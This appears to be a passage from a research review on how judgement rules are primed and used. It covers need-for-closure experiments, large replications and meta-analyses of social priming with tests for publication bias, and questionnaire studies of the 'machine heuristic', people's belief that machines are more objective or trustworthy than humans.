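Webster varied participants' need for closure without using time pressure. Some participants expected to watch a comedy video next, which made the present task seem dull, while others expected a lecture on multivariate statistics. Those expecting the comedy were more inclined to think that a speech revealed the speaker's real opinion (Kruglanski, 2004, *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness*).

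Dullness does not always lead people to blame or credit the speaker. In a further experiment, Webster instead made pressure from the situation the accessible explanation, by telling participants that the research was about people who try to please experimenters by responding to subtle hints. The effect then reversed, and participants who found the task dull were the most likely to attribute an essay to the situation. This happened when an earlier survey suggested that the writer held the opinion in the essay, so her own attitude would have explained it equally well.

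The reversal supports the claim that impatient people accept whatever explanation is accessible. But telling people that the research is about hints from experimenters suggests that such hints are common and worth looking for. The instructions may therefore have made that explanation more believable as well as more accessible.

In *Motivated Cultural Cognition*, Chiu, Morris and colleagues (2000) relied on differences in what people had already learned from their cultures. Earlier research had found that North Americans tend to explain events by the character of individuals, and Chinese people by the character of groups. In one experiment, described in *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness*, people read about a farmer hit by escaped cattle. In one version a single bull had escaped, and in the other the whole herd had.

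Under little time pressure, neither the version nor people's culture made a difference. Under high time pressure, Chinese participants gave more weight to the animals' own dispositions when the herd broke away, and American participants did so when the lone bull broke away. A general increase in careless answers couldn't explain why the same deadline had opposite effects in the two groups. However, the study didn't randomly assign culture or measure which theory came to mind first, so participants may have relied on the theory they trusted most.

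Fu and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by priming culture in people from one place. They showed Hong Kong Chinese participants icons of either Chinese or Western culture, then asked them how Pat should share a bonus with Alex after doing twice as much of the work. An equity rule gives Pat the larger share, while an equality rule splits the money evenly.

Among people high in need for closure, those who saw Chinese icons judged the equal split fairer, while those who saw Western icons preferred to reward the extra work. People low in need for closure showed no such difference. Everyone knew how much each person had done, so the icons probably didn't work by changing how people interpreted the facts. The experiment therefore comes closer than the Donald studies to showing that people changed the rule they used to judge.

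The study still doesn't show that people used a primed rule because they had little time. The researchers measured need for closure with a questionnaire, and people who score high on it may differ in other ways. The icons also primed a whole culture, which could have brought to mind what other people would approve of. *Epistemic Motives and Cultural Conformity*, which reports three studies on similar questions, including one on sharing rewards, concludes that people high in need for closure conform to their culture because they want agreement with others, not to save effort.

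An earlier version of the bonus study used speed of response instead of a scale. Fast responders followed the typical rule of their culture, and slow responders did not. But if "equal shares are fair" comes to mind easily, that alone will make a person answer quickly, so the speed may have resulted from accessibility rather than impatience.

The wish for agreement could also prevent a prime from having an effect. In *Putting the Freeze on Priming*, people high in need for closure followed a prime more than others did when the situation had no clear norm, but less than others when it did. Both results appeared in one experiment, with the same prime, as people moved from one situation to the other. If everyone at the town meeting clearly expects a vote on cost, then, an impatient resident might judge by cost even with "experts are right" fresh in her mind. This is only a suggestion, because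 the experiments measured behaviour, not judgements of a message.

### Deadlines, distraction and low interest

In need-for-closure theory, a deadline, a noisy room, tiredness and a dull task all raise the same desire for a definite answer. This is convenient for experimenters, but what people are able to do differs from one condition to another.

A bored resident can read the leak figures if something catches her attention. Maheswaran and Chaiken (1991) found that people who thought their task was unimportant normally relied on a cue, but processed the message carefully when it conflicted with what the cue led them to expect. If the engineer's arguments were silly, a bored resident might notice and start reading carefully. A resident with thirty seconds left might notice too, but wouldn't have time to read much more.

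Distraction leaves her time to think but takes up her attention. It could stop her from thinking of a second rule, which would favour the accessible one. It could equally stop her from noticing the engineer's title, and without that cue she can't use "experts are right", however accessible it is.

The theories also disagree about how confident a rushed person should be. In the heuristic-systematic model, a deadline stops people before they reach their sufficiency threshold, so it should leave them less confident than they wanted to be. According to need-for-closure theory, people under time pressure consider fewer alternatives and so become more confident. *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness* cites experiments in which time pressure, noise and dull tasks all increased confidence. This favours the idea that a deadline changes what people want, as well as what they have time to do. Asking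 the resident how sure she is could help show which effect is stronger in her case.

A deadline can also affect which rule people choose because some rules take longer. In 1988 Payne, Bettman and Johnson had people choose between gambles on a computer that recorded which payoffs and probabilities they looked at. With 25 seconds for each choice, people mainly worked faster and became somewhat more selective. With 15 seconds, they also changed their method, more often comparing the gambles one feature at a time.

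Rieskamp and Hoffrage later found a similar change when people judged companies under time pressure. More people relied on the most important piece of information, as in the "take the best" heuristic, instead of combining all the information they could find.

These experiments show more about the process than most, because the researchers could see what people looked at. But they give no reason to think that the simpler strategy was more accessible. It was quicker, and Payne, Bettman and Johnson's account of effort and accuracy explains the change without referring to memory. To test accessibility, an experiment with a deadline has to give people two rules that are equally quick to use. Rules based on the author's title and the page count would work, since the resident can take in either at a glance.

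### Combining a rule prime with a deadline

In none of these experiments do people practise one decision rule and then face a real deadline for a judgement on which two rules disagree. The exercise with disputes about old furniture could do this with only a few changes. After practising either the expert rule or the length rule, people would note who wrote the message about the pipes and how long it is. The clock would start after that, so a deadline couldn't make them miss a cue. Half would have 15 seconds to judge the message, and the other half as long as they liked.

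The experimenter should also vary whether the arguments are strong or weak. If the deadline makes people read less, argument quality will affect their ratings less. This would show whether the deadline had increased reliance on rules, before anyone tried to work out which rule people were using.

Suppose people who have practised the expert rule and have plenty of time rate an engineer's message 1.2 points higher than a neighbour's, and a long message 0.8 points higher than a short one. If the deadline only makes people use rules more, both differences might double, to 2.4 and 1.6. If it also favours the practised rule, the difference for expertise should grow more than the difference for length, perhaps to 3.2 while the difference for length stays at 0.8. In that case, the difference for length should grow more among people who have practised the length rule.

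If the experiment uses distraction instead of a deadline, the distracting task should begin with the message, not during the gap before it. Remembering a list of digits straight after the furniture disputes might push the practised rule out of mind. The experimenter would then find a weaker effect of the prime and could wrongly conclude that distracted people don't use accessible rules.

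## Multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of priming

Many of the priming experiments described so far compared groups of only ten or twenty people, so chance could have produced some of their results. Researchers have since checked priming in two ways, which have produced very different results. In a multi-laboratory replication, many teams run the same experiment to a plan fixed in advance and report whatever they find. In a meta-analysis, researchers collect existing studies and average their results.

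Multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses usually report an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. The average primed person scores higher than about 64% of unprimed people if *d* is 0.35, and about 52% if *d* is 0.06.

### Repeating the hostility experiment

In 2016 and 2017, McCarthy and colleagues had 26 laboratories repeat part of Srull and Wyer's 1979 experiment with 7,373 people. The laboratories used only the version with no delay before the story and 30 sentences, of which either 24 or 6 were hostile. Wyer advised on the materials and vetted the plan. The researchers renamed the man in the story Ronald, in case "Donald" made people think of Donald Trump.

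The main analysis covered 5,610 people in the 22 laboratories with at least 100 participants per group. People who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated Ronald 0.08 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.16. The difference in the original study was about 3 points. Participants also rated five ambiguous acts, such as refusing to let a salesperson into the house. For these ratings, the difference between the groups was −0.08 points (−0.18 to 0.01), with lower ratings from people who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences.

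With all 26 laboratories included, both differences were barely statistically significant, but in opposite directions. Making "hostile" more accessible should have raised both ratings, so the tiny increase for Ronald is only weak evidence for priming.

Before the data came in, Wyer pointed out that students would be working through a long booklet in lecture halls, whereas the original participants came to a laboratory in small groups. The students might have hurried through the sentences. But Srull and Wyer had found priming effects in 1980 with a two-hour packet of unrelated tasks. Distraction is also hard to accept as an explanation, because distracted people relied more on a prime in the experiments on distraction. It could still be the explanation if it weakens a prime while people are taking it in but strengthens the prime's influence when they judge. To test this, an experiment would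 have to vary distraction separately at each stage.

In *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*, McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021) tried to give the effect a better chance of appearing. Participants worked in laboratories, except for one online sample, and the comparison group saw no hostile sentences at all. The 29 research sites also ran a second version with their own sentences and story, which they had pretested on local people. The researchers excluded from the analysis anyone who skipped items, ignored the instructions or suspected that the sentences had influenced them.

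*d* was 0.09 (−0.04 to 0.22) among the 1,402 people left in the version with the 2018 materials and 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.15) among the 1,641 left in the local version. Careless data collection is unlikely to explain these results, since in the same data men were about 8 cm taller than women and people who called reading a hobby had read more books.

The exclusions are a weakness because they removed more people from the hostile groups than from the neutral ones (38% against 30% with the 2018 materials), so the remaining groups may have differed in other ways. But with everyone included, *d* was 0.07 in both versions.

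An average effect of zero could also combine assimilation in people who didn't notice the prime's influence with contrast in people who did, the pattern found in the experiment about Thomas. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues asked participants how much they thought the sentences had influenced them. The effect was slightly weaker among people who reported more influence, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Two sizeable effects are therefore unlikely to have cancelled out.

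A better objection is that Ronald wasn't ambiguous enough. In the 2018 replication, even people who had seen few hostile sentences rated his hostility at about 7 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.6 in the original experiment. If readers already found him hostile, the prime had less room to raise their ratings. The local stories should have reduced this problem, because each site chose one that its own pretest participants found moderately hostile, but the effect was no larger.

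The two projects don't rule out a small effect, but they show that any effect is too small for an ordinary laboratory to study in this way. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 2018 effect (a *d* of 0.06), a researcher would need 4,362 people in each group, compared with eight in the original comparison.

### Larger averages in the meta-analyses

In 2004, Decoster and Claypool had found a much larger average shift towards the prime, 0.35, across 45 effects of trait priming on impressions. The average contrast effect was −0.51 when people used the prime as a standard of comparison and −0.68 when they corrected for it.

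Two later meta-analyses covered the effects of priming on behaviour. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) combined 133 studies in which people incidentally saw words linked to an action or goal, such as "achieve", and then did something measurable, such as solving puzzles. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined 351 studies and included pictures and broader ideas, such as money and God, as primes.

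| Source | Evidence | Average *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoster and Claypool | 45 effects on impressions | 0.35 | 0.30 to 0.41 |
| Weingarten and colleagues | 352 effects on behaviour | 0.35 | 0.29 to 0.41 |
| Dai and colleagues | 856 effects on behaviour | 0.37 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| McCarthy and colleagues (2018) | Hostility, 22 laboratories | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021) | Hostility, 2018 materials | 0.09 | −0.04 to 0.22 |
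| McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021) | Hostility, local materials | 0.06 | −0.04 to 0.15 |

The narrow intervals in the first three rows show only how precisely researchers know the average of the studies they collected. If those studies are unrepresentative, adding more like them makes the average more precise but no closer to the true effect.

### How selective publication inflates an average

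Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, reviewed attempts to repeat 49 priming findings. The original studies averaged 63 participants and an effect size of *d* = 0.72.

Suppose the true effect is only 0.06, and researchers run 400 studies of 63 people each. In a study this small, *d* has to be about 0.5 to reach conventional statistical significance. About 17 of the 400 studies will find a significant effect in the predicted direction, mostly by luck, and their average *d* will be about 0.60. The other 383 will average about 0.04. If journals publish all 17 significant results and a random 17 of the others, the published average will be 0.32. This is more than five times the true effect and close to the averages in the meta-analyses, without any fabricated data.

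Researchers would need far fewer than 366 unpublished failures if they could choose which result to report. The chance of at least one significant result in the predicted direction rises from about 4% with one outcome measure to about 20% with five unrelated measures, so 87 studies would be enough to produce 17 successes.

Selection for significant results distorts large studies less. With 630 people, a *d* of about 0.16 is significant, and the significant results would average only about 0.2. Small published studies will therefore tend to show larger effects than big ones, and many tests for publication bias rely on this pattern. The pattern isn't conclusive evidence of bias, because researchers may also use small samples when they have good reason to expect a large effect.

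### What the tests for bias found

McCarthy and colleagues point out that the less precise studies in Decoster and Claypool's meta-analysis tended to have larger effects. Weingarten and colleagues found the same pattern in research on behaviour. They then used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from the sparse side of the distribution and adds them back. One version reduced the average effect from 0.35 to 0.31, and another to 0.21. With the first version, published studies averaged 0.40 and unpublished ones 0.12.

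Weingarten and colleagues also calculated that it would take 57,426 missing studies with no effect to make their average non-significant. This calculation tests only whether the average could be zero, so a large result does not show that the average is about the right size. For the 34 published studies in the invented example, it would take several hundred missing studies, even though their average is five times too large.

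Another test, the p-curve, uses only significant results. A real effect should produce many very small p-values, whereas without an effect the p-values should be spread evenly below .05. Weingarten and colleagues found more very small values than chance would produce, but they estimated that the typical study had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting its effect. Some of the effects may therefore be real, but most of the studies were too small to detect them reliably.

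Random Error Social Psychology's *hostile priming effects seem to be robust* (2016) applied a p-curve to 18 published effects and estimated their average power at 74%, which would mean that about three in four exact repetitions should succeed. Two years later, only one of the 26 laboratories found a significant effect on ratings of Ronald. The laboratories didn't repeat all 18 procedures, so their results don't directly test the estimate, but they are a good reason not to rely on a p-curve alone. According to *Assessing the Evidence for the Effect of "Hostile Priming" on Impression Formation*, journals had also retracted several publications on hostile priming.

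Dai and colleagues tried several corrections, which gave very different answers:

| Correction | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 |
| Adjustment for small studies, using the variance of each estimate (PEESE) | 0.29 |
| Severe selection for significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Adjustment for small studies, using the standard error (PET) | 0.15 |
| Severe selection for significant positive results only | 0.03 |

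Dai and colleagues prefer the third row to the last because their data include negative as well as positive effects. But some negative results would be published even if selection favoured positive ones, and researchers who predict that a prime will increase helping have more reason to write up an increase than a decrease. Severe one-sided selection is an extreme assumption, but selection in that direction is plausible.

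The best support for their conclusion comes from another method, which allows for several results from the same study. With this method, the average stayed above zero even assuming that positive significant results were 10,000 times as likely to appear as other results. However, only three of the 224 reports mentioned preregistration (recording the analysis plan in advance), and the preregistered studies showed no reliable effect. Three reports are too few to disprove priming, but almost all of the positive average comes from studies without this safeguard.

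Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a critique of the meta-analysis, objects to calling the average effect of 0.37 "robust", noting that Dai and colleagues give no range for the effect to expect in a new study. Their estimates imply that true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.4. If the effects are normally distributed, 95% of them lie between about −0.4 and 1.2, and roughly one in six is negative. Even if the average were free of bias, it would therefore be a poor predictor of any particular prime's effect.

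### Failed replications of behavioural priming

Much of the dispute has been about priming's effects on behaviour rather than on impressions. In 1996 Bargh, Chen and Burrows reported that people walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences with words related to old age. In 1998 Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg reported that people did 13% better at trivia when primed with "professor" than when primed with "soccer hooligans". Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce the walking result in 2012, and O'Donnell and colleagues failed to reproduce the trivia result in 2018.

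In a 2012 email, which Weingarten and colleagues quote, Daniel Kahneman warned priming researchers that their field had become the "poster child for doubts about the integrity of psychological research". He cited the exposure of fraud, failed replications and a growing belief that unpublished failures undermined meta-analysis. The same year, John Bargh argued that meta-analysis was the right way to decide whether effects replicate. Researchers therefore already disagreed about what a meta-analytic average could show before the average of 0.35 was calculated.

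Mac Giolla and colleagues collected 70 close replications of priming studies, with about 30,000 participants in total. In 18 of them, the team included an author of the original study. Twelve of these 18 found a significant effect in the original direction, and the average *d* across all 18 was 0.40. None of the 52 replications by independent teams found such an effect, and their average *d* was 0.002.

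Original researchers may know details that their articles leave out, although it would be odd if 52 independent teams had all missed them. If a method works only for its inventors, nobody else can check it. The original researchers may also have more reason to keep trying until something works, or to leave a failure unpublished. To test whether their results come from skill or selective reporting, they could publish a full protocol and commit to reporting the result, then run the experiment alongside an independent team.

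### The defenders' replies

One reply is that "social priming" isn't a single phenomenon. Molden warned against treating it as one, and McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues agree that there isn't even a single "hostile priming effect", because the primes, delays and judgements can vary endlessly. Words about old age can slow people's walking only if an idea influences movement, whereas calling Ronald hostile requires only that an active idea affects how people interpret a story, which is a smaller step. The failure to replicate the walking effect is therefore weak evidence against the effect on judgements of Ronald.

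This is a fair point, but it also weakens the meta-analytic case for priming. If the experiments study different things, an average effect across primes of money, religion and achievement can't support a claim about hostile words, let alone one about rules for judging experts. The point also doesn't answer the evidence against the hostility experiment, which two large projects tested directly.

A second reply is that old materials may no longer bring the same ideas to mind. Schwarz and Strack (2014) complained that one replication had copied historical materials so literally that it failed to recreate the original psychological conditions. Carter and colleagues (2020) raise a similar issue about national symbols. An American flag, for example, could bring different ideas to mind in 2018 than in 2008.

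This may well matter for flags, but it is less convincing for phrases such as "break his nose", whose meaning has hardly changed since 1979. The local versions in the 2021 project also tested the idea fairly directly, and they did no better than the shared materials. A stronger test would first measure whether the prime had made the concept more accessible, for example by timing how fast people recognise related words, and then ask for a judgement. If recognition sped up but the judgement didn't change, the prime would have made the concept more accessible without influencing the judgement.

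The most promising reply is to test the same person many times. *Priming of Social Distance?* (2012) reports a failure to replicate another priming effect. It contrasts such effects with the well-established finding that people recognise "nurse" faster just after reading "doctor". Hundreds of laboratories have replicated this kind of priming, usually with many trials per person.

Some people rate everyone harshly, and when each person gives a single rating, these differences can hide a small effect. Repeated trials help because each person's ratings after hostile words can be compared with their own ratings after neutral words. Suppose each person judges 100 strangers, 50 after each kind of word, and their ratings vary with a standard deviation of 2 points from one stranger to the next. If the hostile words always add 0.08 points, about 200 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the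 effect, compared with 8,724 in the single-rating design.

Repetition has drawbacks, though, because people may work out what the words are for, and one trial may affect the next. An effect that lasts a second or two also doesn't imply that an afternoon's crossword will influence a vote that evening. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues think any hostile priming effect would probably fade very quickly, and they doubt Srull and Wyer's report of an effect after 24 hours. Mac Giolla and colleagues left out studies that compared the same people under different primes, so their average of 0.002 doesn't cover this kind of design.

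Finally, defenders could argue that primes work only when they matter to people, as the relevance account proposes. Weingarten and colleagues found an average effect size of 0.44 when people valued the outcome highly and 0.21 when they did not. This fits the account, but the comparison relies on the same selective literature, and few of the studies randomly assigned people to value the outcome more or less.

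### What the replications mean for rules

The large projects repeated the 1979 hostility experiment, not the 1977 study in which students called Donald "adventurous" or "reckless". Priming might have had more effect in the 1977 study, because the description of Donald was more evenly balanced and the students held each trait word in mind for several seconds. But that study was small and relied on the same general idea. Since the hostility experiment failed to replicate, it would be unwise to trust the size of the 1977 effect without a large replication.

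This makes the resident's crossword less likely to influence her. If 24 hostile sentences barely change how people describe a stranger moments later, a few words such as "professor" and "surgeon" probably won't make a "technical adviser" seem much more like an expert. Changing her rule is harder still, because the effect would also have to spread from the idea of an expert to the whole rule.

The findings on time pressure also need more caution. Many depend on an interaction, such as a trait prime that influenced people only when they were distracted or wanted closure. Interactions reported in small studies are especially likely to be partly due to chance, because detecting an interaction takes many participants. The evidence that people read less when a topic doesn't concern them is a separate matter, because it doesn't depend on priming.

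These findings do not refute accessibility as a principle. People still recall more words when given the category names, and they still recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor". The hostility projects also did not test ideas made accessible by years of use. A laboratory technician who has deferred to specialists for a decade may rely on "experts are right" at a town meeting, even if a crossword could not prime that idea. It is difficult, however, to show that the habit works through accessibility and not through trust in experts.

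Rule primes have had much less scrutiny than primes that use hostile words. There seems to be no multi-laboratory replication of Chaiken's work on "length implies strength", or of the studies that used scenarios about getting along with others, cultural icons and a shared bonus, or privacy primes. The replications of trait priming don't directly count against these studies, and practising a whole inference may well have a stronger effect than reading a related word. But the rule studies come from the same period and the same kind of laboratory as the trait studies, and the one closest to this report's topic was never published in a journal, so there is no particular reason to exempt them from doubts about priming.

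The size of the effect also determines whether the experiment with the furniture disputes is feasible. A basic version with two practice groups and two kinds of author would need about 35,000 people if practising a rule changes the influence of a title by a *d* of only 0.06, but about 1,000 if the change is 0.35. It would be sensible to start with a lot of practice and an immediate judgement, and to try weaker primes or longer delays only if that works.

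## Scales that measure belief in the machine heuristic

Communication researchers have mostly studied judgement rules without priming them. They ask people how strongly they believe a rule, then check whether believers respond differently to a cue that fits it. Much of this work concerns the machine heuristic, the rule that machines are more accurate, objective or secure than people. A questionnaire avoids one weakness of priming, because a belief held for years won't fade within minutes. But it measures how much people trust a rule, and they may trust a rule they seldom think of.

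### From an interface to a rule

The media researcher S. Shyam Sundar described the machine heuristic as part of a wider theory of why people believe what they find online. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) names the theory after four aspects of a technology: modality (text, sound or pictures), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Each can supply cues. A cue brings a stored rule to mind, and the user applies the rule to judge the content's quality and then its credibility. For example, a live chat with an agent on a shop's website might make the user think of good service and infer that a site with good service also has good information.

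Sundar adopts much the same conditions for using a rule as the heuristic-systematic model, including that the rule must be accessible. The 2008 chapter uses "accessible" in its usual sense, since Sundar writes that people can more easily access a rule they use often.

The machine heuristic comes under agency. In an earlier experiment by Sundar and Clifford Nass, people read identical news stories but were told that the stories had been selected by news editors, other users, the computer or themselves. They rated the stories as better when they thought the computer, rather than editors, had chosen them. Sundar suggests that readers probably assumed a machine would be objective and have no ideology. Readers also preferred other users' choices to the editors', which Sundar explains by a different rule, "if others think this is good, I should too".

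These explanations came after the results, and the theory has many rules to choose from. Meinert and Krämer (2022) count 29 in *How the expertise heuristic accelerates decision-making and credibility judgments in social media*. A flashy new feature could make a site more credible through the rule "if it's cool, it's credible", or less credible because users think the feature is only for show. The theory can explain either result unless researchers have separate evidence of which rule people used.

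### The travel agent and the credit card

In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) measured people's belief in the machine heuristic. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants used a chat agent, presented as either a human or a machine, to find and buy a plane ticket. After the agent returned the flight details, it asked for their credit card information, and participants reported whether they intended to provide it. They also responded to five statements about interacting with machines, which measured their belief in the heuristic.

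People were more willing to give their card details to the machine than to the human agent, and this preference was much stronger among those who believed in the rule. The type of agent made no difference among people who did not believe in it. Believers and non-believers were about equally willing to give their details to the human agent.

This last result is the most useful because belief in the rule mattered only when its cue was present, as it should if people were applying the rule. If believers were just more relaxed about shopping online, or tended to agree with any questionnaire item, they should also have been more willing to give their details to the human agent.

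A simpler explanation is that people answered consistently. Someone who says that machines are trustworthy and that they would trust a machine with their card may have answered much the same question twice. This would produce the same pattern, because neither answer concerns human agents. The outcome was also an intention, and people may be more careful when making an actual payment.

### Believing a rule without thinking of it

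Sundar and Kim say that believers in the machine heuristic have higher "cognitive accessibility" of it, by which they mean a stronger prior belief in it. In the heuristic-systematic model, strength of belief is perceived reliability, and accessibility is a separate condition for using a heuristic.

Suppose the message about the town's pipes comes from an automated leak-analysis system. If someone asked the resident whether machines are more objective than people, she would strongly agree. But when she sees the signature, she thinks about her water bill and what the neighbours will say. The rule never occurs to her, so it has no effect on her vote.

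The resident's neighbour is married to a man who sells automated systems and says "machines don't take sides" at every dinner party. The neighbour thinks of this rule as soon as she sees the signature, but she considers it nonsense. The rule is more accessible to her than to the resident, but she would score lower on the questionnaire.

The questionnaire doesn't measure this difference because it states the rule, which nobody does at the town meeting. People answering the questionnaire only have to decide whether they agree with the rule, much as people in Tulving and Pearlstone's memory experiment had less to retrieve when they were given the category names.

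The travel agent results are therefore compatible with two quite different explanations. As a simplification, the average effect of the machine cue on a group is

$$\text{effect} = p \times r$$

where *p* is the chance that the cue brings the rule to mind, and *r* is how much willingness rises when it does. Accessibility affects *p* and perceived reliability affects *r*. The table uses invented numbers.

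| | Chance that the rule comes to mind | Rise in willingness if it does | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only belief differs: high scorers | 50% | 40 points | 20 points |
| Only belief differs: low scorers | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Only accessibility differs: high scorers | 50% | 40 points | 20 points |
| Only accessibility differs: low scorers | 0% | 40 points | 0 points |

Under both explanations, high scorers will favour the machine and low scorers won't. Since the five statements measured belief, the first explanation is the more natural reading of the results.

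Sundar and Kim's wording is partly defensible, because belief in a rule and its accessibility probably go together to some extent. People who trust a rule are likely to use it more, and frequent use makes it more accessible. But researchers would need to measure accessibility separately to find out how closely the two are related. They could adapt the method of Higgins, King and Mavin (1982), who counted a trait as accessible if a student wrote it down first. Participants could see several chat agents and write down whatever came to mind about each one. Some would mention unprompted that a machine is objective or secure. Others would not mention this but would agree with it when asked later. If only belief matters, this second group should favour the machine as much as other believers do.

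### A better measure of belief

*Are you aware of what you are watching?* (Oh and Park, 2022) shows a more basic problem with early measures of the machine heuristic. The 89 participants in its experiment preferred a machine video recommender to a human one, even though some of the recommended videos were inappropriate. But participants with high trust in machines had a negative attitude towards the recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with the travel agent results.

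Oh and Park measured trust in machines with three statements: that machines are more objective than humans, that they make better ethical decisions, and that their decisions don't harm others. A person could easily accept the first and reject the second. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of items, was 0.56, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. With three items, 0.56 implies an average correlation between answers of roughly 0.3, so two people with the same score might have held different beliefs. Random error in the score would tend to hide a relationship, not reverse it. So the odd result may reflect this mixture of beliefs, the small sample, or real disappointment among people who had expected more from a machine.

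In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) developed a more careful scale in three surveys with 1,129 people in total. They took the items partly from a formal analysis of the concept and partly from an open-ended survey of 270 people. In a second survey, they gave the items to 448 people and used exploratory factor analysis to find which items people tended to answer alike. They then checked this structure on another 411 people with confirmatory factor analysis. The new sample matters because some patterns in any one set of answers are due to chance.

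The final scale has seven items. Yang and Sundar treat them as reflecting a person's level of belief, so someone who believes more strongly should score higher on all seven. They also identified six groups of words that people use to describe machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. These groups are "formative" indicators, meaning they help make up the belief instead of reflecting it. Formative indicators don't have to occur together. For example, debt, illness and damp housing can all contribute to a family's hardship, even if few families have all three. Likewise, a person may see machines as fair but not expert.

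This is a clear improvement on three loosely related statements, though any gain in consistency comes partly from having more items. Seven items with an average correlation of 0.3 would have an alpha of 0.75. Factor analysis can show that the items measure one thing, but not that people use the belief when they judge a machine. Even a perfectly consistent scale would still present the rule to everyone who answered it.

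A single score also hides that people can hold opposing rules about machines. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, distinguish a positive machine heuristic (machines are more accurate and precise than people) from a negative one (machines can't make nuanced subjective judgements). They studied automated content moderation, where software decides which posts to remove, and found that users who distrust other people tend to view machines more positively.

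The resident could easily believe both rules. She might trust a machine to measure leaks but not to decide which street can best cope with roadworks, and the pipe plan involves both tasks. A prime that changed which rule she thought of could change her vote without changing her belief in either. Accessibility should matter most in cases like this, and a high score for belief in the positive rule wouldn't predict her vote.

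### Belief that predicts trust without a label effect

A more recent experiment raises doubts about what belief in the machine heuristic predicts. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short tweet that made either an accurate or an inaccurate factual claim. The tweet came from the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People then rated the source's credibility, objectivity, bias and accuracy.

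People who endorsed the machine heuristic more strongly rated the source as more credible, objective and accurate, and less biased. But across the whole sample, ratings did not differ significantly between human and AI sources. Jung and colleagues call this the "evanishing effect", in which people recognise the label but it doesn't consistently change their ratings.

A rule such as "if it's a machine, it is objective" should affect ratings of the bot and not of the journalist. An overall link between belief and credibility is therefore weak evidence that people used the rule, because people who trust machines may also be more trusting in general, or more inclined to choose high numbers. The travel agent experiment gave better evidence because belief made no difference to how people treated the human agent.

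Jung and colleagues found a difference between the human and the AI source among people who strongly endorsed the heuristic. However, this came from a post hoc analysis, meaning one chosen after seeing the results. There are many ways to divide people into strong and weak believers, and this study had four ratings to compare. If researchers tried three divisions on each of four unrelated ratings, they would have about a 46% chance of finding at least one significant difference where none existed. The real figure would be lower, because ratings of credibility and accuracy tend to go together, but still well above 5%.

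Small subgroups add to the uncertainty. If strong believers made up a third of the sample, only about 39 of them would have seen each type of source. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.64, which is a large effect for a label on a tweet. The lack of an overall effect is less surprising, because *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review of 47 studies, found that naming AI as the author mostly had no effect on credibility or had one only under certain conditions.

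People who believe more strongly in the machine heuristic can trust a machine more even when labelling it as a machine reduces trust overall. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot labelled as either AI or human. Among the people who knew it was AI, those who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic found it more neutral (a correlation of .51) and changed their minds more (.33). But people who thought they were talking to a human found their partner more neutral on average than the AI group did, and their confidence in the theory fell by about 13 percentage points, compared with 7. The correlations within the AI group therefore don't show that the machine heuristic made the chatbot persuasive.

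Ballot and colleagues also measured belief in the heuristic after the debate, and they point out that the debate could have affected that belief, rather than the reverse. Someone who has just lost an argument to a chatbot may be less willing to agree that machines are neutral. Measuring the belief a few weeks before the debate would avoid this problem.

### Ways to detect a rule in use

When a cue changes a judgement, researchers often infer that people used a heuristic. There is good evidence that cues affect perceived credibility. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found an average effect of 0.31 on a scale similar to *d*, with larger effects for cues about the source than for likes and shares. But a cue can also have an effect without a heuristic, because a reader may think carefully and decide that a doctor's title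 is good evidence. Bellur and Sundar (2014), in *How Can We Tell When a Heuristic Has Been Used?*, object that researchers claim people used particular heuristics without measuring their use directly.

Researchers can also ask people why they trust a machine. In the interviews for *When the source is a bot*, about a dozen participants gave reasons for trusting Microsoft's Bing-Chat that the researchers classed as the machine heuristic. One said "This technology knows everything", which is close to stating the rule. Another said "I don't know, I just really trusted it", which is harder to interpret. Sundar had suggested in 2008 that people are often unaware of the rules they use and can only report that a message feels credible. If so, a person using the rule would give the second answer, but so would a person who liked the clear layout. The researchers didn't find the rule when the same people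 used Google, so participants weren't just giving a stock answer about computers. But Google shows a list of sources to choose from, while Bing-Chat writes the answer itself, so the two tasks differ in more than the rules they prompt people to use.

Response times don't depend on people's insight into their own thinking. Meinert and Krämer reasoned that a heuristic saves effort, so people who use one should decide faster. In their experiment, 185 people chose between two sources of information, and they chose faster when a cue to expertise was present. But they still took other information into account, which Meinert and Krämer treat as a problem because they define a heuristic as a strategy that ignores everything except one cue. This is less of a problem in Chaiken's model, where people can use a rule and study the evidence too. Faster choices are also ambiguous, because an expert's title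 could make the choice easier for someone who is weighing all the evidence. They could also result from a rule other than "experts are right" that favours the same source.

Bellur and Sundar recommend that researchers both manipulate a heuristic and measure it, then analyse the results with moderated mediation. Mediation analysis estimates how much of a cue's effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case thinking of the heuristic. Moderation means that the size of an effect depends on another variable, such as how strongly a person believes the heuristic. They illustrate the method with simulated data.

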